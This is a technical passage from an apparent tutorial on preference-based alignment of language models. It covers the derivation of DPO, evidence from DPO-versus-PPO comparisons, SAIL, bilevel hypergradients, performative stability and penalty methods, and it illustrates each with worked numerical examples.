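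The formula is older than language models. Rafailov and colleagues take it from earlier work on reinforcement learning, and Zeng and colleagues trace it to economic models of people who maximise a reward minus a cost, such as the cost of processing information. If the reference policy is uniform and $\beta=1$, it is the rule that Ziebart and colleagues used to model taxi drivers.

The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution, which a neural network can only approximate. The normaliser is a bigger obstacle, because it is a sum over all possible responses. Estimating it by sampling can miss rare responses that account for most of the sum. $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses from the reference policy. Suppose that one response in a million has a reward of 2, all others have a reward of 0, and $\beta=0.1$. The rare response contributes $10^{-6}\times e^{20}\approx485$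 to $Z(x)$, and all the others contribute about 1. The optimal policy would give the rare response 99.8% of the time, but a thousand samples would almost certainly miss it, and the estimate of $Z(x)$ would be 1. Sampling from $\pi^*_r$ token by token is no easier, because the probability of the first token depends on a sum over everything that could follow it.

### Direct preference optimisation

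Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through its own optimal policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi^*_r(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\log Z(x)\big].$$

The normaliser is still there, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the normaliser cancels:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_r(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_r(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

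With the numbers above and $\beta=1$, this gives $\log(0.7/0.5)-\log(0.3/0.5)=0.336+0.511=0.847$, the gap between the two original rewards.

Zeng and colleagues substitute this expression into the reward-model loss and get a bilevel problem. Its upper level picks the reward parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded comparisons most probable, with every reward gap written in terms of $\pi^*_{r_\phi}$, and its lower level requires that $\pi^*_{r_\phi}$ be optimal for $r_\phi$. DPO then drops the lower level. It replaces $\pi^*_{r_\phi}$ with a policy $\pi_\theta$ whose parameters it can adjust directly. This policy has an *implicit reward*,

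$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big],$$

and DPO puts it where the reward model used to be, minimising

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

To compute the loss, a developer needs only the probabilities that the two models give to the recorded responses, each of which can be calculated exactly by multiplying token probabilities. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair more incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

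DPO usually works from a fixed dataset, so the two levels it combines were already separate. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, note the same separation in their bilevel problem when it uses comparisons alone. DPO therefore merges two consecutive training jobs into one, and the developer doesn't have to keep a reward model in memory or generate any text during training. The same substitution works for demonstrations. SPIN uses it with the expert's response as the winner and the model's own response as the loser.

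### What the missing constraint allows

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Any policy that does the same is then optimal for its own implicit reward, so the constraint that DPO drops would not have excluded it.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small counterexample to show that the assumption matters. In it, a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which response 1 beats response 2.

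| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Policy from reward fitting and exact RL | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives response 1 probability $a$ and response 2 probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$. This is zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive, so a policy can minimise the DPO loss while putting 90% of its probability on a response that the reference policy never gives and no annotator has seen. The optimal policy under the KL penalty cannot do this, because it multiplies the response's reference probability of zero by a finite number. Xu and colleagues conclude that every policy obtainable by reward fitting and exact reinforcement learning also minimises the DPO loss, but that the converse fails.

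The counterexample applies less to real language models than it seems to, because their output layer gives every token a nonzero probability. Suppose instead that the reference probabilities are 49%, 49% and 2%, that $\beta=1$, and that a reward model scores the three responses 2, −2 and 0. The optimal policy then gives them probabilities of 97.7%, 1.8% and 0.5%. Dividing the first two probabilities by ten and moving the rest to response 3 leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the first two. But this second policy is now also optimal for some reward, which scores response 3 about 5.4 points above response 1. That reward fits the comparison just as well, so a reward model could in principle make the same mistake.

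The methods differ in how they treat responses that the comparisons don't cover. A separate reward model predicts rewards for these responses, and reinforcement learning applies the KL penalty to the responses the policy generates. DPO never samples from the policy, so its loss has no term that changes when probability moves to a response outside the dataset. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses. Both DPO and the learned reward model overrated some responses that were missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while the policy trained with PPO kept such responses at low probability.

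Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't use DPO when the comparisons cover the possible responses poorly. Taken literally, that would rule out DPO for language, because every dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Whether DPO is suitable depends instead on how well the network generalises from the pairs it was trained on, which only experiments can show.

### PPO against DPO

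The first experiments favoured DPO. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used models of up to 6 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare the outputs with human-written summaries of Reddit posts. At a sampling temperature of zero, which removes randomness from the output and was PPO's best setting, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%. In a separate study, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available PPO model but couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it did better than Pythia-2.8B without fine-tuning, so we can learn little from the dialogue results about PPO at its best.

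A year later, Xu and colleagues got the opposite result after improving PPO. They found that three changes mattered: rescaling the estimated advantages of actions, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference policy towards the trained one. On the easiest level of APPS, a set of programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the problems after supervised fine-tuning alone and 18.0% after a basic version of PPO. With all three changes, PPO reached 44.4%. Almost any method could therefore look good when compared with untuned PPO.

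Their main dialogue test used HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-4 rated the PPO model's response better in 42% of cases, the DPO model's better in 30%, and the two equal in 28%. Xu and colleagues also ran *iterative DPO*, which generates new responses from the current policy, labels them with a reward model and trains on them. Against that version, PPO won 36%, tied 36% and lost 28%. A reward model not used in training scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718, so on this measure fresh data closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

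The gap on programming contests was much larger. Xu and colleagues allowed ten submissions per problem on CodeContests, where the fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while iterative DPO reduced it to 3.2%. Ordinary DPO solved none and produced many meaningless snippets of code. Fresh data can't be the whole explanation, because iterative DPO had it too, along with nearly perfect labels from automatic tests.

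These results are from 2024 and cover models that are now old. Zeng and colleagues still conclude in their 2026 tutorial that reinforcement learning appears necessary for getting the most out of language models. They also recommend running DPO online, meaning on newly generated responses, to limit its problems. But the head-to-head figures they cite for PPO come from Xu and colleagues, so the tutorial is evidence of what specialists believe in 2026 more than a new test.

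### The same reduction for on-policy comparisons

Iterative DPO treats each batch of new responses as a fixed dataset. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, instead start from the coupled problem, in which the responses come from the policy that is optimal for the reward being fitted. They use the same formula to replace the reward, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[F_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)\big],$$

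$$F_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)=\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward from DPO and the average is also over the annotators' verdicts. There is only one level left, but $\theta$ now appears in two places, inside $F_\theta$ and in the distribution of the responses. The product rule therefore gives a gradient with two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)F_\theta\Big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta F_\theta\big].$$

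The second term is the DPO update on freshly sampled pairs. The first term is new and has the form of a REINFORCE update with $F_\theta$ in place of the reward. Both terms need only ordinary gradients of the policy's log-probabilities, so a developer can add the new term to existing DPO code.

The new term can help exploration in some cases, but it can also do harm. Ding and colleagues say that it helps by making the policy generate pairs that are as diverse as possible. To see the harm, suppose the policy is already optimal for the annotators' true reward. The DPO term is then zero on average, because the implicit reward predicts the right preference probability for every pair. The new term generally isn't zero, because it favours responses that appear in pairs with predictable verdicts. Take two equally good responses and an awful one that loses to either of them 99% of the time. The average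 of $F_\theta$ is about −0.69 on the pair of good responses and about −0.06 on a pair of one good response and the awful one. The new term therefore raises the probability of the awful response, although the policy has learned nothing new to justify the increase. PARL's objective produces the same distortion, and removing the lower level doesn't fix it.

SAIL can also run without annotators during the online stage. The preference labels then come from a mixture of the policy's implicit preferences and an estimate from the original dataset. These labels depend on $\theta$ as well, which adds a third term to the gradient. If all the labels came from the policy, the objective would be highest when the policy's implicit preferences were certain for every pair of responses, whether or not people agreed with them. Self-labelling can therefore strengthen the policy's existing preferences, but it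 adds no new information about what people want.

### SAIL's experiments and later theory

Ding and colleagues tested three variants of SAIL. The first keeps the responses from the dataset and lets the policy relabel some of them. In the second, the policy writes and labels some new responses. The third also uses new responses but has a reward model label them. For the main tuning experiments, they trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They searched for the best share of new data and the best weight on the extra gradient, then applied the chosen settings to Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) with a larger dataset, UltraFeedback. Win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, and those for Qwen1.5 are against the preferred responses in the dataset.

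| Method | Qwen1.5: gain in win rate over DPO | Qwen1.5: extra training time | Phi-3: win rate | Llama 3: win rate | Llama 3: MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | 34.2% | 39.1% | 8.05 |
| SAIL, dataset responses, own labels | 3.9% | 12% | 40.9% | 36.4% | 8.08 |
| SAIL, own responses, own labels | 11.6% | 86% | 46.7% | 50.4% | 8.33 |
| SAIL, own responses, reward-model labels | 11.4% | 189% | 42.3% | 47.2% | 8.61 |

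Ding and colleagues conclude that all three variants beat DPO on win rate, but their figures for Llama 3 contradict this for the variant without new responses. The two variants that generate new responses do better than DPO on all three models, which supports training on-policy. This result is weaker evidence for the extra gradient, because the baseline is DPO on a fixed dataset, so both the data and the gradient differ. Ding and colleagues left iterative DPO out of their main baselines because of its cost. Their best settings used at most 30% new responses and weighted the extra gradient at 0.2 or 0.3. In the self-labelled variant with new responses, a weight above 0.4 could make training unstable.

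The 2024 work did not settle whether an algorithm would find the optimum of SAIL's objective. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) provides what it describes as the first convergence guarantees. It adds a reverse-KL penalty to the objective and proves that, under certain conditions, stochastic gradient ascent converges from anywhere in the permitted region, with the error shrinking by a roughly constant factor per step. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses unreliable verdicts by optimising SAIL's objective for the worst distribution of verdicts within a set distance of the assumed one. Both papers take the objective as given, so neither shows whether the optimum is the policy people would want.

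### From pairs to ranked lists

The reduction also works if people rank several responses instead of comparing two. The *Plackett–Luce model* treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator first picks the best response from the whole list, with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For a list of two, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities of these choices, so the normaliser cancels at each stage and the implicit reward can again replace the reward model.

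*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* extends SAIL in this way. The current policy writes a list of responses, a fixed reward model ranks them, and the gradient includes a term for the policy's effect on the list, like the extra term in SAIL. To allow for errors in the ranking, the loss gives the observed ranking a weight of $1-\rho$ and the worst possible ranking a weight of $\rho$. With four responses there are 24 possible rankings, but the method doesn't have to try them all, because the worst one sorts the responses from lowest implicit reward to highest.

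In experiments on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the preferred ones in UltraFeedback. The fine-tuned starting model won 24.6% of the time and the pairwise SAIL baseline 25.0%. Training on lists of four without the allowance for errors gave a win rate of 23.8%, so longer lists did not help by themselves. With the allowance set to $\rho=0.05$, training on pairs gave 27.7% and training on lists 28.9%, which suggests that most of the gain came from the allowance. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters showed a similar pattern at lower win rates.

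These experiments include neither PPO nor offline DPO among the online baselines, so they can't establish whether online methods outperform offline ones. But they show that training a policy on its own responses doesn't guarantee better ones. The reward model that supplied the rankings placed the 8-billion-parameter pairwise model above its starting point on 67.2% of prompts, while the pairwise model's win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose by less than half a percentage point.

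## How the designer's gradient passes through the policy

DPO and SAIL remove the lower level by writing the reward in terms of its own optimal policy. A designer who wants to place a workbench or set a tax rate usually can't do this and has to work with both levels. The natural approach is to improve the reward in small steps. Each step requires knowing how the upper-level objective would change if the reward parameters changed slightly and the policy adapted to the new reward. This derivative is called the *hypergradient*.

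The toll authority could use a simple formula to work out how drivers would react, but in reinforcement learning the designer needs another way to work out how the policy will change.

### Deriving the hypergradient

Written as a sum over trajectories, the designer's objective in PARL is

$$G\big(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)\big)=\sum_\tau \rho\big(\tau;\theta^*(\phi)\big)\,U_\phi(\tau)+Z(\phi).$$

Here $\rho$ is a trajectory's probability and $U_\phi$ is the designer's score for it. The product rule separates the direct effect of the reward parameters from their effect through the policy:

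$$\nabla_\phi G=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\nabla_\phi U_\phi(\tau)\big]+\nabla_\phi Z(\phi)}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_\tau U_\phi(\tau)\,\nabla_\phi\,\rho\big(\tau;\theta^*(\phi)\big)}_{\text{effect through the policy}}.$$

Nobody can sum over all trajectories, but the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. This turns the sum into an average that a program can estimate from samples. The logarithm of $\rho$ is itself a sum of contributions from the starting state, the environment and the policy, and only the policy's contribution depends on $\phi$. The effect through the policy is therefore

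$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[U_\phi(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}(a_t|s_t)\Big],\qquad \nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}=\Big(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*(\phi)}.$$

The matrix $d\theta^*/d\phi$ records how far each policy parameter would move if a reward parameter changed. One could estimate it by retraining the policy after a small change to each reward parameter, but that would take one training run per parameter. *Implicit differentiation* avoids this by using a property of the optimum. Let $V(\phi,\theta)$ be the lower-level objective. At the best response its slope is zero:

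$$\nabla_\theta V\big(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)\big)=0.$$

This holds for every $\phi$, so the left-hand side stays at zero as $\phi$ changes, and its derivative with respect to $\phi$ is zero too:

$$\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V+\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=-\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\big]^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V.$$

The mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V$ measures how much a change in the reward changes the objective's gradient with respect to each policy parameter. The *Hessian* $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V$, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the policy parameters, measures how sharply the objective curves around its peak. The formula contains the inverse of the Hessian because the same change in the reward moves the optimal policy further when the peak is flatter.

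The formula can be checked on a prompt with two responses, A and B. Let the reward gap in A's favour be $g$, let the reference policy be uniform, and let the policy's only parameter $\theta$ be the log-odds of A, so that A has probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$. The derivative of the KL-penalised objective in $\theta$ is $p(1-p)(g-\beta\theta)$, which is zero at $\theta^*=g/\beta$. With $\beta=1$ and $p=0.7$ at the optimum, the mixed derivative is 0.21 and the second derivative is −0.21, so $d\theta^*/dg=1$. In general $d\theta^*/dg=1/\beta$, so a given change in $g$ moves the optimal log-odds ten times as far at $\beta=0.1$ as at $\beta=1$.

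The 0.21 in this example is also the policy's *Fisher information*, a measure of how quickly its log-probabilities change with its parameters. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that in bilevel inverse reinforcement learning the inner Hessian is a constant times a Fisher matrix, provided that the inner problem is solved exactly and the policy class is rich enough.

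For a large model, the Hessian is the part that takes the most computation. A policy with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries. A program can avoid storing the matrix by solving a linear system using only Hessian-vector products. But each product is an average over sampled trajectories, and sampling noise can cause large errors in the solution when the Hessian is close to singular. Several later methods don't use second derivatives.

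### A-PARL and its convergence rate

PARL's algorithm, A-PARL, replaces the optimal policy with a partly trained one. In each round it takes $K$ policy-gradient steps on the current reward, evaluates the hypergradient as if the resulting policy were optimal, and takes one step on the reward parameters. Stopping after $K$ steps causes errors in both the trajectory distribution and the derivatives inside the average. Chakraborty and colleagues bound these errors by the distance between the policy's parameters and the optimal ones. Under their assumptions, this distance shrinks geometrically as $K$ grows.

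Their main theorem says that after $T$ rounds

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\nabla_\phi G\big(\phi_t,\theta^*(\phi_t)\big)\big\|^2\le\frac{C}{T},$$

where $C$ depends on the starting point, the step sizes and the smoothness of the problem. Ten times as many rounds therefore reduce the guaranteed average squared gradient to a tenth. A small gradient means that small changes to the reward would hardly alter the objective. It doesn't mean that the reward is the best one, because $G$ can have many local optima and saddle points.

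PARL calls this result a sample-complexity bound, but $T$ counts reward updates, not trajectories. The analysis assumes an oracle that returns every gradient and second derivative exactly. The comparison table in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* lists a bound on iterations for PARL but none on samples. Chakraborty and colleagues say that standard stochastic optimisation techniques would extend their analysis to sampled estimates.

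The assumption of a unique lower-level optimum is harder to accept. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest satisfying it with a softmax policy, which assigns each action a number and converts these numbers into probabilities. But adding the same amount to every number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the best parameters are never unique and the Hessian is singular. Without a KL or entropy term, there may be no optimum. For example, if response A has a reward of 1 and the other response has a reward of 0, raising the log-odds of A always increases the expected reward. A KL penalty makes the optimal *distribution* unique, after which one can remove the redundant parameters or differentiate the distribution itself.

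The theorem also relies on the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition*, which keeps the policy from getting stuck on plateaus. It requires a constant $\mu>0$ such that

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(\phi,\theta)\|^2\ge\frac{\mu}{2}\Big(V\big(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)\big)-V(\phi,\theta)\Big)$$

for every policy. In other words, a policy far below the optimum must face a steep slope. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the squared slope divided by the shortfall is $p^2(1-p)$. This is 0.125 when the policy gives A half the time, but only about 0.0001 when it gives A 1% of the time, and no positive $\mu$ covers every $p$. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, make the general objection that researchers have established only a non-uniform version of the condition for such problems, in which the constant varies with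 the policy. If the policy never strays near zero probabilities, some $\mu$ may still work, but it can be tiny, and $C$ grows as $\mu$ shrinks.

PARL's printed formula for the Hessian also omits a term that arises because the distribution of trajectories depends on the policy. The formula only averages the second derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities, weighted by reward. With rewards of 1 and 0 and $p=0.7$, the true second derivative is −0.084, but the printed formula gives −0.147. PARL finds a similar omission in other pipelines. The error does not necessarily invalidate the convergence theorem, since an oracle could supply the correct Hessian, but Chakraborty and colleagues use the same formula to argue that the Hessian is invertible for softmax policies.

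### What the experiments compared

Chakraborty and colleagues report results on three simulated robot tasks. In Walker, a two-legged robot must move forward quickly without falling. In DoorOpen, a robot arm opens a door, and in ButtonPress, it presses a button. The door and button positions vary at random. Simulated teachers compared pairs of trajectories using the task's true reward, with some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes added to make the teachers more like people. The baselines were PEBBLE, PEBBLE with SURF's additional unlabelled data and augmentation, and an "oracle" trained directly on the true reward.

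Averaged over five random seeds, A-PARL came close to the oracle's return with up to 63% fewer samples than the baselines. After 500,000 environment steps, its arm could open the door, while PEBBLE's got stuck.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the hypergradient. All the methods used the same hyperparameters, which makes the comparison with PEBBLE fairly direct. But according to the appendix, the experiments used first-order approximations. It doesn't specify which derivatives they kept, so the results don't test the formula with the inverse Hessian. The comparison with SURF is weaker because Chakraborty and colleagues limited SURF's augmentation for fairness, and they acknowledge that more or better augmentation could improve it significantly.

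### An exact gradient that points away from the truth

Even an exact hypergradient can make the reward worse. In the earlier constructed two-response example, with $\beta=1$ and pairs of identical responses labelled by coin flip, the coupled objective peaked at a reward gap of 0.72 instead of the true 0.847. Splitting the hypergradient into its two parts explains the shift. At the true gap, annotators prefer A 70% of the time, and the policy writes A equally often.

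The direct effect of raising the gap is $2p(1-p)(0.7-\sigma(g))$, which is zero at the true gap because the reward model already predicts the right preference. The effect through the policy is nonzero, and is found by multiplying three numbers for each kind of pair and adding the results.

| Pair | Probability | Average log-likelihood of the label | Change in the pair's log-probability per unit of gap | Product |
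|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 49% | −0.693 | 0.6 | −0.204 |
| A and B | 42% | −0.611 | −0.4 | 0.103 |
| B and B | 9% | −0.693 | −1.4 | 0.087 |
| Total | 100% | | | −0.014 |

The total is negative, so an algorithm that follows the hypergradient reduces the gap even though it was exactly right. It stops at a gap of about 0.72, where the direct effect (+0.012) and the effect through the policy (−0.012) cancel. Alternating retraining stays at 0.847.

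### Stable points and optimal points

The two procedures find different solutions because they treat the data differently. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues work out this distinction for predictions that influence what they predict. Their example is a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. Applied to rewards, let $L(\bar\phi,\phi)$ be the loss of a reward model with parameters $\phi$ on comparisons from the policy trained on $\bar\phi$. A *stable* point and an *optimal* point then satisfy

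$$\phi_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_\phi L(\phi_{\text{stable}},\phi),\qquad \phi_{\text{opt}}=\arg\min_\phi L(\phi,\phi).$$

A stable reward is the best fit to the data that its own policy produces, so refitting doesn't change it. An optimal reward has the lowest loss when its effect on the data is also counted, and refitting usually changes it. In the two-response example, 0.847 is stable and 0.72 is optimal.

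Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If the coin lands heads with probability $0.7+0.2\theta$ when the forecast is $0.5+\theta$, the stable point is $\theta=0.25$. The forecast and the true probability are then both 75%, and the average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Its error is lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

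A forecaster paid for low error would choose 83%, while someone who wants to know the coin's bias would choose 75%. An RLHF designer who wants to learn what people prefer is like the second person. The case for retraining is also stronger in RLHF, because the coin's behaviour changes with the forecast, whereas a change in the reward model changes which pairs people see but not how they judge a given pair. The true reward is therefore stable if the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly and the policy gives every response some probability.

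Stability is less attractive when the designer cares about the loss itself. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable point has the highest possible value of that loss. In reinforcement learning, where an environment may react to the policy deployed in it, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that repeated retraining is meant to find stable policies, which can be suboptimal. For a tax authority or a road planner, then, the hypergradient is the gradient of the right objective.

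### Discarding identical pairs

When there are only two responses, discarding identical pairs removes the distortion, because every remaining pair contains both. But the average must be taken over only the remaining pairs. If discarded pairs counted as zero, they would score better than any remaining pair, and the best gap would be infinite, because the policy would then produce only identical pairs.

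With three responses, the objective can fail badly even after this correction. In another constructed example, A and A′ are equally good, and each beats B 90% of the time. The true rewards of A, A′ and B are 2.20, 2.20 and 0. With a uniform reference and $\beta=1$, the policy gives A and A′ a probability of 47% each and B 5%. Most usable pairs then compare A with A′, where annotators split evenly, and the average log-likelihood is −0.626.

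If the designer changes the reward of A′ to −10, the policy almost never writes A′, nearly every usable pair compares A with B, and the average log-likelihood rises to −0.325. The coupled objective is much higher under this reward, even though A′ is a good response, because the policy now rarely produces comparisons whose outcome is unpredictable. A gradient method that starts near the true reward may never reach this one, but an objective that ranks it so highly is a poor guide to what people want.

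### When the reward model is too simple

Accounting for the policy can help when the reward model can't represent people's preferences everywhere. Different policies then produce data that call for different rewards, so repeated retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the data don't shift too much when the model changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the limit on this shift as the ratio of the loss's curvature to its smoothness constant. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) states that when these conditions fail, a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute.

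In a constructed example of such a failure, a short, a medium and a long response have true rewards of 0, 2 and 1. The reward model can only add a fixed amount for each step up in length, so it can't rank the medium response highest. The policy starts out uniform, with $\beta=0.2$, and the reward model is fully refitted in each round to comparisons from the latest policy.

| Reward | Amount per step in length | Short | Medium | Long | Average true reward |
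|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Retraining, round 1 | 0.43 | 1% | 10% | 88% | 1.09 |
| Retraining, round 2 | −0.48 | 91% | 8% | 1% | 0.18 |
| Retraining, round 3 | 1.61 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Retraining, round 4 | −1.00 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0.01 |
| Optimum of the coupled objective | 0.08 | 21% | 32% | 47% | 1.10 |
| Stable point | 0.13 | 15% | 29% | 56% | 1.14 |

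Once the policy writes mostly long responses, most comparisons are between medium and long responses, and medium tends to win. The refitted reward is then higher for shorter responses, so the policy writes mostly short ones, and longer responses tend to win the next comparisons. From round 4 on, the fitted amount keeps swinging between about 1.97 and −1.00. The coupled objective, with identical pairs discarded, avoids this oscillation because it accounts for how the policy will react to a change in the reward.

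But the stable point gives a slightly better policy than the coupled optimum, so the problem is how the retraining was done. A developer could reach the stable point by taking smaller steps or by pooling the comparisons from all rounds. With pooling, if each round contributes the same number of usable pairs, the fitted amount goes from 0.43 to 0.06, 0.14 and 0.13, and stays close to the stable value.

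Pooling also did well in experiments with language models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter model, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model to simulate the annotator. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far led to much higher scores from the simulated annotator than the alternatives, such as using only the latest round's comparisons. The reward models became more robust over the rounds, though the gains mostly shrank after the third. Training the reward model takes more compute each round, but pooling is much simpler than working with an inverse Hessian.

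There is some direct evidence that correcting for the feedback loop can help too. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reverses the roles, so that the policy leads and the reward model responds by retraining on the policy's outputs. Implicit differentiation again gives a gradient with two parts, the ordinary policy gradient and a "steering" term for the policy's effect on the next reward model. The Hessian in the steering term is that of the reward model's loss.

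The steering term acts like an adjustment to the reward of each response. In its simplest approximation, it lowers the score of responses that the reward model currently overrates and raises the score of those it underrates. Ordinary training ignores the term, so a policy may exploit an error in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting data may reinforce that error. In small neural-network simulations, Gauthier and colleagues found this failure particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward. Giving it more capacity could substantially improve ordinary training. The exact steering term can also do harm, because it also favours responses that would lead the next reward model to overrate them.

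They then trained Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters against a reward model with only its final layer trainable, and had another language model judge the answers to 817 questions. A version of the correction that used the simulated annotator when choosing responses won 440 comparisons against ordinary training and lost 256. That is not a fair test of the gradient, because ordinary training didn't have the same information at that stage. A version without this extra access, which estimated the correction from successive reward models, won 242, lost 201 and tied 374. This advantage is small and comes from a single small model. The reward model could also barely adapt, and that is the setting where such a correction should help most.

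## Algorithms that avoid second derivatives

Implicit differentiation gives a hypergradient that contains an inverse Hessian. A large policy's Hessian is too big to store or invert, and iterative solvers still need estimates of second derivatives. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng and colleagues point out that these estimates require either a model of the environment or a prohibitive number of sampled trajectories.

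Standard bilevel theory doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because it usually assumes that the lower level minimises a strongly convex cost. Such a cost has an invertible Hessian and a single minimum, which moves smoothly when the upper level changes. The negative of a policy's expected reward generally isn't convex. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 only if it turns left at two junctions in a row, which it does with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Its expected reward is $pq$. Never turning left earns 0 and always turning left earns 1, but the policy halfway between them, $p = q = 1/2$, earns only 1/4. Convexity would require it to earn at least 1/2. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty makes the optimal policy unique, but as Yang and colleagues note, the problem stays nonconvex.

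Reinforcement learning has a weaker property that helps. Shen and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal if no small change can improve it, provided that one adjusts the action probabilities directly and every state has some chance of being the starting state. The methods below use either this property or the formula for the optimal policy.

### Charging for suboptimality

A *penalty method* removes the requirement that the policy be optimal and charges for any shortfall instead. The designer then chooses the reward parameters $\phi$ and the policy parameters $\theta$ together:

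$$\max_{\phi,\theta}\;G(\phi,\theta)-\lambda\Big(\max_{\theta'}V(\phi,\theta')-V(\phi,\theta)\Big).$$

Here $G$ is the designer's objective and $V$ is the policy's objective. The expression in large brackets is the *value penalty*, which is zero if the policy is optimal for the reward and positive otherwise. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

In the toll road example, when the toll is $t$ euros and $q$ drivers use the motorway, the drivers' combined benefit is the value of the time they save minus the tolls they pay, or $10q-q^2/200-tq$ euros. The benefit is highest at $q=1000-100t$, which is the traffic that actually results. Under this method, the authority plans both the toll and the traffic, but pays $\lambda$ euros for every euro by which the drivers' benefit under its plan falls short of the maximum at that toll.

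| λ | Toll in the plan | Traffic in the plan | Drivers who would come | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10.00 | 1,000 | 0 | €0 |
| 10 | €5.26 | 526 | 474 | €2,493 |
| 100 | €5.03 | 503 | 497 | €2,500 |

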